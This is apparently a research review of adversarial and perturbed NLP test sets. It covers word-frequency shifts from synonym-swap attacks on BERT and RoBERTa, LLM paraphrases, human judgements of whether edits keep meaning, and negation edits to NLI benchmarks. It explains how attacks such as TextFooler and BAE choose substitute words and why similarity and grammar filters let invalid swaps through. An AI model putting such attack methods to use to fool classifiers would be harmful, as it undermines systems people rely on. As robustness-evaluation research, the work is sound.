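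They then trained models on text altered to lower its n-gram frequency. Lowering the frequency of word pairs raised average accuracy under attack on IMDb from 10.7% to 69.3%. The standard method, which uses the model's own gradients to find damaging edits, reached 68.2%. On AG News, the standard method was slightly ahead, at 86.1% against 85.5%. The two methods thus protect a model about equally well, but both use the same synonym lists, so some of the benefit may come from training on those words.

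### Swaps made by people

People choose substitutes from their own vocabulary, which should favour familiar words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyses 170 IMDb reviews that 43 crowd workers edited to fool RoBERTa. The workers could see which words the model relied on most. Four automated attacks edited the same reviews, and the analysis covers only edited reviews that other workers judged to have kept their sentiment.

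| Source of the swaps | Mean fall in log frequency | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The typical human substitute is a little under twice as rare as the word it replaces, while TextFooler's is about 12 times as rare. One would expect some drop in frequency even with human substitutes if the original text usually already uses the most common word for a thing.

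BAE gets its replacement words from BERT rather than a thesaurus. It blanks out a word and takes the 50 words to which BERT assigns the highest probability in the gap, as Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) explain in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. The average fall of 2.0 suggests that words likely in context are often still uncommon, although BAE's swaps also vary more than those of any other attack in the table.

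Word frequency fell by almost the same amount in successful and failed attempts. For TextFooler the fall was 2.5 in both cases, and a statistical test across all the attacks found no effect of success. If rare words were what fooled RoBERTa, successful edits should contain more of them than failed ones. This similarity is further evidence that the fall comes from how an attack builds its candidate list.

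The figures are best compared within a single study. Against RoBERTa on IMDb, the genetic attack lowered log frequency by 1.5 here but by 2.8 in the earlier measurements. The requirement to preserve sentiment may have removed some of the oddest swaps. The human data come from one dataset and a small group of workers whose language skills nobody recorded.

Machine swaps also leave fewer opinion words. Of the words people replaced, 22.9% are in a standard list of sentiment words, compared with 20.7% of their substitutes. The share falls from 19.8% to 14.2% for TextFooler and from 16.5% to 4.3% for BAE. Part of this drop could be an artefact if the list omits rare sentiment words. But a review with fewer recognisable opinion words is harder for any classifier to label, so this loss may matter more than the fall in word frequency.

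### Parts of speech and recurring words

A swap can also change the grammar of a sentence. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) examined BeamAttack on five tasks, including detecting rumours and propaganda, in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Like BAE, BeamAttack takes its candidates from a language model, in this case usually RoBERTa. It keeps several partly edited versions of a text at once and extends the most promising ones.

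The researchers ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger on successful attacks that had swapped a single word. In 2,130 of them, the original and the edited text had the same number of tags:

- 933 texts (43.8%) had no change in any tag.
- 851 texts (40.0%) had exactly one change.
- The other 346 (16.2%) had two or more.

Swapping one word can change several tags because the tagger uses context to tag the neighbouring words. The analysis leaves out the almost 10% of single-word swaps in which the number of tags changed. If they were included, the share of swaps with no tag changes would be about 40%.

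More than half of the swaps therefore disturb the grammar in some way, but the overall mix of parts of speech probably shifts much less, because changes in opposite directions, such as from proper noun to common noun and back, happen at similar rates and largely cancel out. The number of tags changed also depends on the style of the text. In propaganda detection, which uses news articles, 58% of the swaps left every tag unchanged. In rumour detection, which uses Twitter threads full of links and user names, swaps more often changed two or three tags.

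With no synonym list to limit its search, BeamAttack introduced "facts" in 559 of 6,503 successful attacks, "advertisement" in 488 and "caps" in 301. These are ordinary words, so adding them might barely change the average log frequency, but it would show up in a comparison of the original and perturbed vocabularies, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The target model directly shapes BeamAttack's new vocabulary, because the search returns to whichever words push the classifier towards the wrong label.

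### Paraphrases written by language models

Newer perturbed sets often come from a language model that rewrites the whole text. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, used a model to paraphrase each of 53,966 benchmark questions five times, instructing it to keep the meaning and avoid negations. The frequency of the new words therefore depends on which words the model tends to use, rather than on a synonym list.

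Those habits differ from the pattern of synonym swaps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rewrite eight collections of human texts without changing the meaning. They ranked the words in each version by frequency and measured how steeply frequency declines with rank:

$$f(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}$$

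Here $f(r)$ is the frequency of the word with rank $r$, and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper decline. They fitted one slope to the 2,000 most common words and another to the rest.

Among the common words, the rewritten text has a flatter slope in seven of the eight collections. In ANTIQUE, a collection of informal answers to questions, the slope fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The 10th most common word is about 134 times as frequent as the 1,000th with the human slope, and about 80 times as frequent with Llama's. The model uses the most common words less and somewhat rarer words more, such as "significant" for "important" and "typically" for "mostly".

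Among the rarer words, frequency drops faster in the rewritten texts than in the originals in all eight collections. In ANTIQUE, the slope rose from 1.65 to 1.85. The rewritten texts contain fewer specialised words such as "catalyzes" and fewer emotional words such as "humiliated". The same pattern appeared in three of the collections at different randomness settings and, with small variations, with two other models.

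Word frequency thus still falls among common words but rises among rare ones. A paraphrase moves vocabulary towards the middle of the frequency range, whereas a synonym swap can introduce a rare word such as "odoriferous". *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019) reported a similar tendency in machine-generated adversarial text, which used words that were slightly more common than those in the human originals. For example, one machine text used "responses", which occurs about 19 million times in a web corpus, where the human had written "reactions", which occurs 7 million times.

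Huang and colleagues also found a higher type-token ratio in the rewritten texts. Shorter texts could explain part of this, since Llama cut the average financial answer from 133 words to 106. But in ANTIQUE the average length rose from 40 words to 41, so length cannot explain the increase there. They used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may rewrite text differently.

Instructions can override a model's usual word choices. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for ten paraphrases of each sentence in rarer words and ten in more common words. They kept the versions with the rarest and the most common words if three annotators agreed that the meaning was the same. One original sentence began "Two songs from the movie", which became "Two musical selections from the cinematic production" in the rarer version and "Two tunes from the film" in the common one.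 Even the common version replaces "songs" with the less common "tunes", because the original already used the obvious word.

On GSM8K problems, three models scored about 8 points higher on the versions meant to have more common wording. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, got 71.5% right instead of 63.6%. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to frequency. The paper's text gives 738 pairs for maths and 526 for translation, but its frequency table reverses these totals. In the set of 738, the versions labelled as rarer tend to have the higher frequencies. Longer or more awkward phrasing could also explain part of the gap.

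White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, controlled frequency more tightly. They generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, for 67 points of English grammar, with 1,000 pairs per point at each of three frequency levels. The median content word is about 160 times rarer at the rarest level than at the most common, a larger fall than under any of the four swap methods against RoBERTa. All seven base models tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, assigned lower probabilities to the sentences with rarer words, but their accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The losses were concentrated where the answer depends on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object or whether a noun refers to a woman. Both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so rare words do less harm in this test than in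 sentiment analysis, where a single unfamiliar adjective may express the whole opinion.

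## Whether swapped words keep the meaning and the label

Replacing a word with a rarer one doesn't affect a benchmark's labels as long as the two words mean the same thing, but often they don't. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a positive film review in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many human readers would probably agree with the new prediction. But the edited review keeps its positive label, so a test set would count BERT's answer as an error.

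Every label is copied from the original, so this kind of shift doesn't show up in label counts or in a comparison of each item's recorded label before and after the edit. Someone has to read the edited texts to find it.

### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that many bad swaps come from the lists of candidate words. One of their examples is a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For "recommend", it lists only "commend" under the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. The PWWS attack puts all three on the same list without checking which sense the sentence uses, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

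Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG News texts that PWWS had edited to fool BERT. They used software to guess the sense of each original word, then checked whether the substitute was a synonym in that sense. Of the 26,600 substitutes, 20.2% were synonyms in the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different verb tense.

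The 75.4% may be too high, because software that guesses word senses makes mistakes, and a wrong guess can make a good swap look bad. On the other hand, a synonym with the right sense can still fit the sentence poorly, as in the odd-sounding "I highly commend it."

A replacement that matches the wrong sense of a word changes the text's meaning more often than its label. A football report, for example, is still sports news after several clumsy swaps. The label is more likely to change in sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI), where one word can decide the answer.

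Other attacks take their candidates from word embeddings or a language model. Chiang and Lee collected the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and generated 30 candidates for each word in three ways. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
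|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

All three lists contain, on average, fewer than one synonym of the right sense. The last column probably includes some acceptable words, since WordNet doesn't list every near-synonym and nobody rated these candidates by hand. When the original word is hidden, BERT's list contains almost as many antonyms as synonyms of the right sense, presumably because "good" and "bad" fit the same gap. The embedding lists contain no antonyms because antonyms were moved apart when that embedding space was built.

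### Filters that let bad swaps through

Attacks filter their candidates, so a poor list need not lead to a poor test set. Chiang and Lee therefore tested three common filters.

A threshold on word similarity removes antonyms but not synonyms of the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms, and 0.43, worse than chance, against other forms of the same word. When the original word is "recommend", raising the threshold therefore tends to remove "commend" before "recommends".

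Sentence similarity is even less selective. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and compared the changed texts with the originals, using the same sentence encoder as TextFooler. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

The third filter is LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 of these errors per text, or about 22%.

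### What human readers make of the edited texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. Hauser and colleagues combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

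Such a high figure is plausible because each swapped word is another chance to change the meaning. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News text. If each swap had an independent 80% chance of preserving the meaning, all nine would preserve it in only 13% of texts.

Whether a perturbed text keeps its label depends heavily on the attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label film and service reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw a mix of original and perturbed reviews, but never both versions of the same review.

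| Attack | Source of candidates | Readers chose the recorded label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4 |
| PSO | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 63.5 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 |
| Faster genetic attack | Word embeddings | 84.2 |
| TextFooler | Word embeddings | 85.9 |
| Kuleshov | Word embeddings | 86.8 |
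| IGA | Word embeddings | 87.5 |
| None (original reviews) | | 88.8 |

Readers identified the sentiment of reviews altered by the four attacks that use word embeddings about as accurately as that of the originals, with no significant difference. TextFooler can therefore garble a review and still leave its sentiment recognisable. On reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance. This fits the lists of candidate replacements, which include antonyms when BERT suggests the words but not when they come from the embedding space.

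Readers had to choose between two labels, so these figures don't separate reviews whose meaning was reversed from reviews that were unreadable. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) added a "cannot tell" option. They showed readers 50 short Yelp reviews from each of three attacks, and 50 original reviews. The HotFlip and TYC attacks use the target model's gradients. The table gives the results for the stronger of two attack settings.

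| Reviews | Same sentiment (%) | Opposite sentiment (%) | Cannot tell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 6 | 7 |
| TextFooler | 69 | 21 | 10 |
| HotFlip | 57 | 27 | 15 |
| TYC | 33 | 33 | 34 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these attacks partly "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the text itself. TextFooler does worse here than in the larger study, possibly because changing one word affects a short review more. With only 50 reviews per attack, chance could also explain several points of the difference.

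### Whose error it is

If an edit reverses the meaning of a text, a model that changes its answer is right. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, argues that the mistake then belongs to the validity checker, the second model that approved the edit. An attack counts as a success when

$$F(x) \neq F(x') \quad\text{and}\quad S(x,x') \geq \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the target model, $x$ and $x'$ are the original and edited texts, $S$ is the checker's similarity score and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. Both conditions can hold because $F$ is wrong or because $S$ is too high. In one of Morris's NLI examples, the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side. The edit turns the hypothesis that two men are sitting into one about two women standing. The target model changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct, but the similarity score hardly registers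 the change.

Morris also measured how easily the checker can be fooled. One attack replaced at least three words with antonyms and was designed to keep the similarity score high. The other was an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier, with the same checker as a filter. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real model errors. The evidence is indirect, because it depends on the assumption that every successful synonym attack is valid, and nobody read the texts to check.

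There is also reason to expect wrong labels to be more common among successful attacks than among edits in general. A good classifier tends to change its answer when the sentiment really changes, so a search for changed answers will tend to find texts whose sentiment has reversed. *Double Perturbation* (2021) offers some support. Human annotators judged that a synonym swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of original texts, compared with 71% of nearby texts that the attack had constructed so that the swap would change the model's answer. Those nearby texts had already been through other edits, which may also have made their sentiment less clear.

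### How much wrong labels can lower a score

In a task with two labels, let $a$ be the share of items on which a model gives the true label and $v$ the share whose recorded label is true. Assume that all other recorded labels are the reverse of the true ones, and that the model is equally accurate on both groups. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = va + (1-v)(1-a)$$

The second term is there because a model that misreads an item with a reversed label gets credit for the mistake. Take a model that is right on 95% of true labels and a set in which 65.5% of the recorded labels are right:

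$$A = 0.655 \times 0.95 + 0.345 \times 0.05 \approx 0.64$$

The model scores about 64%. It has apparently lost 31 points, although it understands the edited texts as well as the originals.

The 65.5% figure is only an illustration. Morris cites human studies in which edits preserved meaning "around 65% of the time", but that number may be TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by 5, which doesn't measure the share of texts that kept their meaning.

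The calculation is also a worst case, because many invalid items have an unclear label rather than a reversed one. Xu and colleagues' figures for TextFooler give a more moderate estimate. If the same model matches the recorded label on half of the "cannot tell" reviews, it scores about 72% on the edited reviews and 86% on the originals. Wrong and unclear labels would then account for a drop of about 14 points.

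The target model scores zero against the original labels on a set of successful attacks. But in a two-label task, its answer was right wherever the swapped words reversed the correct label. Readers judged that the label had reversed in about a fifth of the TextFooler reviews in Xu and colleagues' sample.

### Scores that count only correct items

Researchers in fact verification have tried to include validity in the score. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, define the potency of an attack $a$ as

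$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}(1 - f_s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of systems tested, $f_s$ is the score of system $s$ on the attack's items, and $c_a$ is the share of those items that are correct. A correct item is grammatical, has the right label and follows the rules of the task. Thorne and colleagues estimated $c_a$ by checking about 100 items per attack. They tested six systems from 2018 on FEVER, a dataset of short claims to verify against Wikipedia.

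| Source of claims | Average loss of score (%) | Correct items (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Original claims | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| Rules learned from a model's errors | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| WordNet swaps plus paraphrase | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The WordNet attack replaced nouns and adjectives, then translated each claim into another language and back. It caused the largest drop in score, but only about a third of its claims were correct, so its potency was about half that of the original claims. Some of the incorrect claims used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Others broke the rules of the task without necessarily changing the label, for instance by replacing a name with a pronoun.

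Potency can still overstate an attack's strength, because multiplying by $c_a$ assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect items. In the WordNet set, 66% of items were incorrect and the average loss was 65.6%, so in principle nearly all failures could have been on incorrect items. Scoring systems only on items that people have checked would avoid this assumption.

Language models that rewrite whole claims can still change their meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B rewrote the claim so that it mentioned 2007. A fact-checking system that accepts the rewritten claim has not clearly made a mistake, because the rewrite is closer to the truth.

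AtomEval, published in April 2026, looks for such changes in three steps:

1. Split the original claim and the rewrite into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and an optional modifier such as a date.
2. Reject the rewrite if one of its facts matches an original fact in exactly three of these parts and differs in the fourth.
3. Otherwise, start from a score of 1 and subtract up to 0.3 each for lost facts, contradictions and unsupported additions, and up to 0.1 for copying the evidence.

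Human annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites (52%) invalid. AtomEval's detectors found 61% to 88% of the faults, depending on the type. They were weakest on contradictions, which are often only implied.

In the main experiment, language models rewrote 400 false claims to fool a checker based on Llama 3. Once AtomEval excluded invalid rewrites, the success rate fell for all 15 combinations of rewriting model and strategy. With the strategy of obscuring a claim through indirect wording, Mistral-7B's rate fell from 51.8% to 24.0%, and GPT-4's fell from 6.8% to 5.8%. Mistral-7B, the weaker model, had therefore looked far more effective partly because it changed the meaning of more claims.

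Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest relative loss, from 55.5% to 52.0%, when it left information out. This is surprising, since removing the year from the claim about *Reign Over Me* would make the claim true. AtomEval may be too lenient here, because it still gives 0.7 to a rewrite that loses every original fact but has no other fault. The result therefore depends on the cut-off.

### Whether smaller edits solve the problem

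Defenders of synonym attacks can argue that small edits are more often valid. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023) while building RobTest, a toolkit for measuring robustness. Three annotators judged 50 successful attacks for each type and size of edit. An attack was valid if the edited text kept its label and the meaning of the part that determines the label.

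| Share of words changed | Synonyms: valid (%) | Language-model substitutes: valid (%) | Other forms of the same word: valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 46 | 100 |
| 10% | 32 | 44 | 100 |
| 30% | 20 | 32 | 100 |
| 50% | 14 | 20 | 98 |

Smaller edits are more likely to be valid, and Chen and colleagues found that edit size predicted validity better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or fluency did. But even when only 5% of the words were changed, which is one word in a 20-word sentence, more than half of the synonym edits were invalid. RobTest gives edits of this size about half the weight in its final score, so much of a model's synonym score still comes from invalid items.

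The near-perfect result for swapping a word with another form of the same word depends on the definition of validity. Chiang and Lee consider most of these swaps invalid because they break the grammar, but RobTest's annotators accepted them if the meaning was clear.

Stricter filters are another option. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar check. The success rate of attacks on BERT across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Strict thresholds also reject good synonyms, so the drop can't be used to estimate how many of the earlier attacks were invalid. Some of the remaining successes expose a weakness in the model. For example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

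Adjusting attacks to preserve meaning may work better for some kinds of text. In *PromptRobust* (2023), the researchers adjusted each attack this way, and five volunteers who compared 100 edited prompts with their originals found at least 85% acceptable. The researchers edited the instructions given to a model, not the test items, so the result may not carry over to benchmarks like IMDb or SNLI. When Wang and colleagues edited test items to build Adversarial GLUE, only about 10% of the generated items passed human checks.

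## Negation edits: few new words, large changes in labels

Adding "not" to a main verb often changes an item's label, while a synonym swap should preserve it. Someone therefore has to read and relabel every negated item. These edits hardly change the dataset's vocabulary, but they can change its label balance a great deal, even if nobody planned it.

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) made negation edits to the NLI datasets SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE (recognising textual entailment). RTE is much smaller than the other two, with 5,767 pairs, and has only two labels, entailment and no entailment.

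### Negation in the original sets

Hossain and colleagues first trained a neural network to find negations, including word parts such as the "im-" in "impossible". They ran it on the three benchmarks and on several collections of ordinary English.

| Texts | Sentences with a negation (%) |
|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.19 |
| RTE | 7.16 |
| MultiNLI | 22.63 |
| Wikipedia | 8.69 |
| Books | 28.45 |
| Film reviews | 28.97 |
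| Written conversations | 29.92 |

SNLI contains few negations because its premises are image captions, which describe what is in a picture. Negations are about as common in MultiNLI as in ordinary English.

Many of these negations do not affect the label. Hossain and colleagues read 100 pairs with a negation from each benchmark and found that removing the negation would not change the label in 76% of the RTE pairs, 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 48% of the SNLI pairs. One SNLI premise describes a man "with no shirt on" performing with a baton. It entails that a man is doing things with a baton, regardless of what he is wearing.

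Negation words can still predict the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced this to how crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, workers had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Negation is a quick way to write a false sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false hypothesis was that she is not taking money for any of them.

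Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word $w$ and a label $k$ with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,k) = \log\frac{p(w,k)}{p(w)\,p(k)}$$

The PMI is zero if the word is as common with that label as elsewhere. Suppose that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 60% of those containing "never" are. The PMI is then $\ln(0.6/0.333) \approx 0.59$. In the real data, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with majority baselines of 34% to 35%. Negation accounts for only part of this gain over the baselines, because even the most indicative words are fairly rare and the classifier could use many other cues.

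The link between negation words and contradiction seems to come from the writing task rather than from contradiction itself. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes NLI pairs made from right and wrong answers to questions about films, in which negation words were not among the top cues for non-entailment. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three strongest cues for contradiction were all negations in the part written by lay people, but only one of the top three was a negation in the part written by experts under a different protocol.

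### Adding "not" to 1,500 pairs

Hossain and colleagues built their perturbed sets in four steps:

1. Pick 500 pairs at random from each benchmark.
2. Negate the main verb of the premise and the main verb of the hypothesis by hand, adjusting the grammar where necessary.
3. Combine the sentences into three new pairs: one with only the premise negated, one with only the hypothesis negated, and one with both negated.
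4. Have two annotators label each new pair independently, and let a further person settle disagreements.

This gave 1,500 new pairs per benchmark, or 4,500 in total. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.85 on RTE, 0.81 on SNLI and 0.72 on MultiNLI, so the MultiNLI labels are the least certain.

Every new pair contains a negation. Four of the six sentences in each group of three pairs have a newly negated verb, so at least 67% of the sentences in the SNLI-based set are negative, up from about 1%. That is more than twice the rate in any of the ordinary texts. The wording otherwise changes little, and the topics stay the same. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, so this edit does not add rare words as synonym swaps do.

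The labels change in less obvious ways, because "not" does not simply reverse them. Take two pairs that both start as entailment:

| Premise and hypothesis | Premise negated | Hypothesis negated | Both negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two people are working on computers" / "Two people are near the computers" | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| A building's lot had been vacant / "The lot had been vacant" | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |

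In the pair about the lot, the hypothesis repeats the claim in the premise, so one "not" reverses the label and a second one restores it. In the pair about computers, people who are working on computers must be near them, but people who are not could be anywhere. Negating the premise removes most of its information, and negating the hypothesis as well does not restore it.

Sometimes the negation falls outside the relevant part of the sentence. In one RTE premise, Dr. Pridi was forced into exile and Field Marshal Pibul took power again. This entails that Pibul was a field marshal. The edit negates only the statement that Pridi was forced into exile, so the entailment still holds.

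The original benchmarks have roughly equal shares of each label by design. Hossain and colleagues chose not to force an equal balance on the new pairs, with this result:

| New pairs based on | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Neutral (%) | Total variation from an equal balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 21.1 | 78.9 (no entailment) | | 0.29 |
| SNLI | 16.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 | 0.23 |
| MultiNLI | 24.8 | 35.9 | 39.3 | 0.09 |

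Most of the skew follows from logic. In SNLI, a negated caption leaves much open, so the share of neutral pairs is 62.0% when only the premise is negated and 69.8% when both sentences are, compared with 37.6% when only the hypothesis is. In RTE, only 9.0% of the pairs with a negated hypothesis are entailments. A premise can entail a negated hypothesis only if it contradicted the original one. RTE's "no entailment" label covers both contradictions and neutral pairs, and probably few of those pairs are contradictions.

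The edit also weakens the link between negation and contradiction. Among the original development items that contain a negation, the most common label, presumably contradiction, accounts for 54.4% in SNLI and 50.2% in MultiNLI. In the new pairs, all of which contain a negation, contradictions make up 27.0% and 35.9%. A model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction will be wrong more often on the new pairs. Separate counts of words and labels would not show this change, because it is a change in how often negations and contradiction labels occur together.

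### Accuracy against the majority baseline

Hossain and colleagues trained three models on each benchmark's original training data and tested them on the new pairs. RoBERTa, a leading model in 2020, performed best overall.

| RoBERTa's accuracy (%) | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 75.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| New pairs | 62.5 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| Majority baseline on the new pairs | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |

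RoBERTa scored 62.5% on the new RTE pairs, 16 points below a baseline that always answers "no entailment". This doesn't show that RoBERTa lacked skill, because the baseline benefits from nearly four in five of the new pairs having that label, while RoBERTa was trained on balanced data. On MultiNLI, where the labels are close to balanced, RoBERTa's similar score of 66.7% was 27 points above the baseline.

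The shift in label balance cannot explain the whole drop in RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI or MultiNLI. Even if its accuracy on its best and worst labels differed by 100 points, the total variation bound implies that the shift could lower overall accuracy by at most 8.5 points on MultiNLI, where it lost 21.2, and about 23 points on SNLI, where it lost 39.7. On RTE, the shift could account for all of the 13.3 points lost, but only if RoBERTa had been right on about 99% of the original entailments and 53% of the other pairs.

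Some evidence from unedited text also points to a real weakness in handling negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, sorted the negations that already occur in several other benchmarks by whether removing them would change the answer. On SST-2, RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.95 where the negation made no difference and 0.86 where it did. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the scores were 0.62 and 0.47. The fall was larger on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question (0.92 to 0.67), but only about 20 of its items had a negation that mattered. Editing cannot explain these gaps, though items whose answers depend on a negation may be harder in other ways.

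### What the models learned from the new pairs

Hossain and colleagues then added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the remaining 30%.

| RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out new pairs (%) | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original data only | 64.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| Trained on original data and new pairs | 88.2 | 75.3 | 67.3 |

A model can gain a lot on RTE just by learning the new label balance, so RoBERTa's larger gain there than on MultiNLI may not mean it learned to handle negation better in RTE. If the held-out pairs have the same balance as the whole set, always answering "no entailment" scores about 79%. Getting from 64.4% to that level takes no understanding of negation and would account for 14.5 of the 23.8 points gained, or about 60%.

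This split is only rough. RoBERTa may never have gone through a stage of always giving the same answer, and a model with some skill can use the label balance to improve its guesses when it is uncertain. Some of the remaining 9.3 points could therefore also come from the label balance. But to reach 88.2%, the model must have recognised at least some entailments.

On SNLI, RoBERTa finished 19 points above the majority baseline, twice its margin on RTE, so the SNLI result may reflect more learning about negation even though it looks smaller. MultiNLI had little label imbalance to learn. RoBERTa's 3.3-point gain there is also hard to distinguish from chance, because the test has only 450 pairs and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The other two models gained 6.0 and 2.6 points.

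A later result shows how easily a label shift can be mistaken for progress. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) gave BERT extra training on pairs of Wikipedia sentences, where it had to tell whether the second sentence was the one that followed the first or a version of it with a negation added or removed. They then trained it on the original RTE data and tested it on Hossain and colleagues' pairs. They report that the large version of BERT improved from 53.4% to 78.9%.

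That score exactly matches the majority baseline, as do the scores for each kind of edit: 80.2% with only the premise negated, 91.0% with only the hypothesis negated and 65.6% with both. BERT almost certainly predicted "no entailment" for every new pair. It still scored 66.5% on the original RTE development set, so it could still distinguish pairs in general. It had apparently learned that a negation means "no entailment".

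RoBERTa-large did better without this extra training, scoring 84.7% on the RTE pairs and 69.9% on the MultiNLI pairs. On the SNLI pairs it scored 56.0%, still slightly below the majority baseline of 56.5%.

### Appended negations that keep the label

The stress test by Naik and colleagues adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis. Unlike the edits in Hossain and colleagues' sets, this keeps the label balance exactly the same, and it changes the words far more. The added clause is identical in every item and makes up a third of the edited text when the original hypothesis has ten words.

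Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across six models from 2017 and 2018. When Naik and colleagues examined the errors, they found that the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, with no increase in false contradictions. One would expect "not" to push the models towards contradiction, and *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) describes the test that way. Naik and colleagues suggest that the extra words affected the models more than the negation did, by making the hypothesis less similar to the premise.

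Another of their sets supports this explanation. It appends "and true is true", which has no negation. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on half of the development data was:

- 70.5% on the original items
- 53.3% with "and true is true"
- 47.2% with "and false is not true"

About 17 of the 23 points are therefore lost without any negation, so the drop reflects the effect of irrelevant clauses more than that of negation. At most about 6 points are due to "not", and the word "false" may account for some of those.

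The effect of negation on accuracy can differ between datasets. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues in which adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses lowered model accuracy to almost zero on entailment and neutral items. SNLI contains very few negations, which may have made them an especially strong cue for models trained on it.

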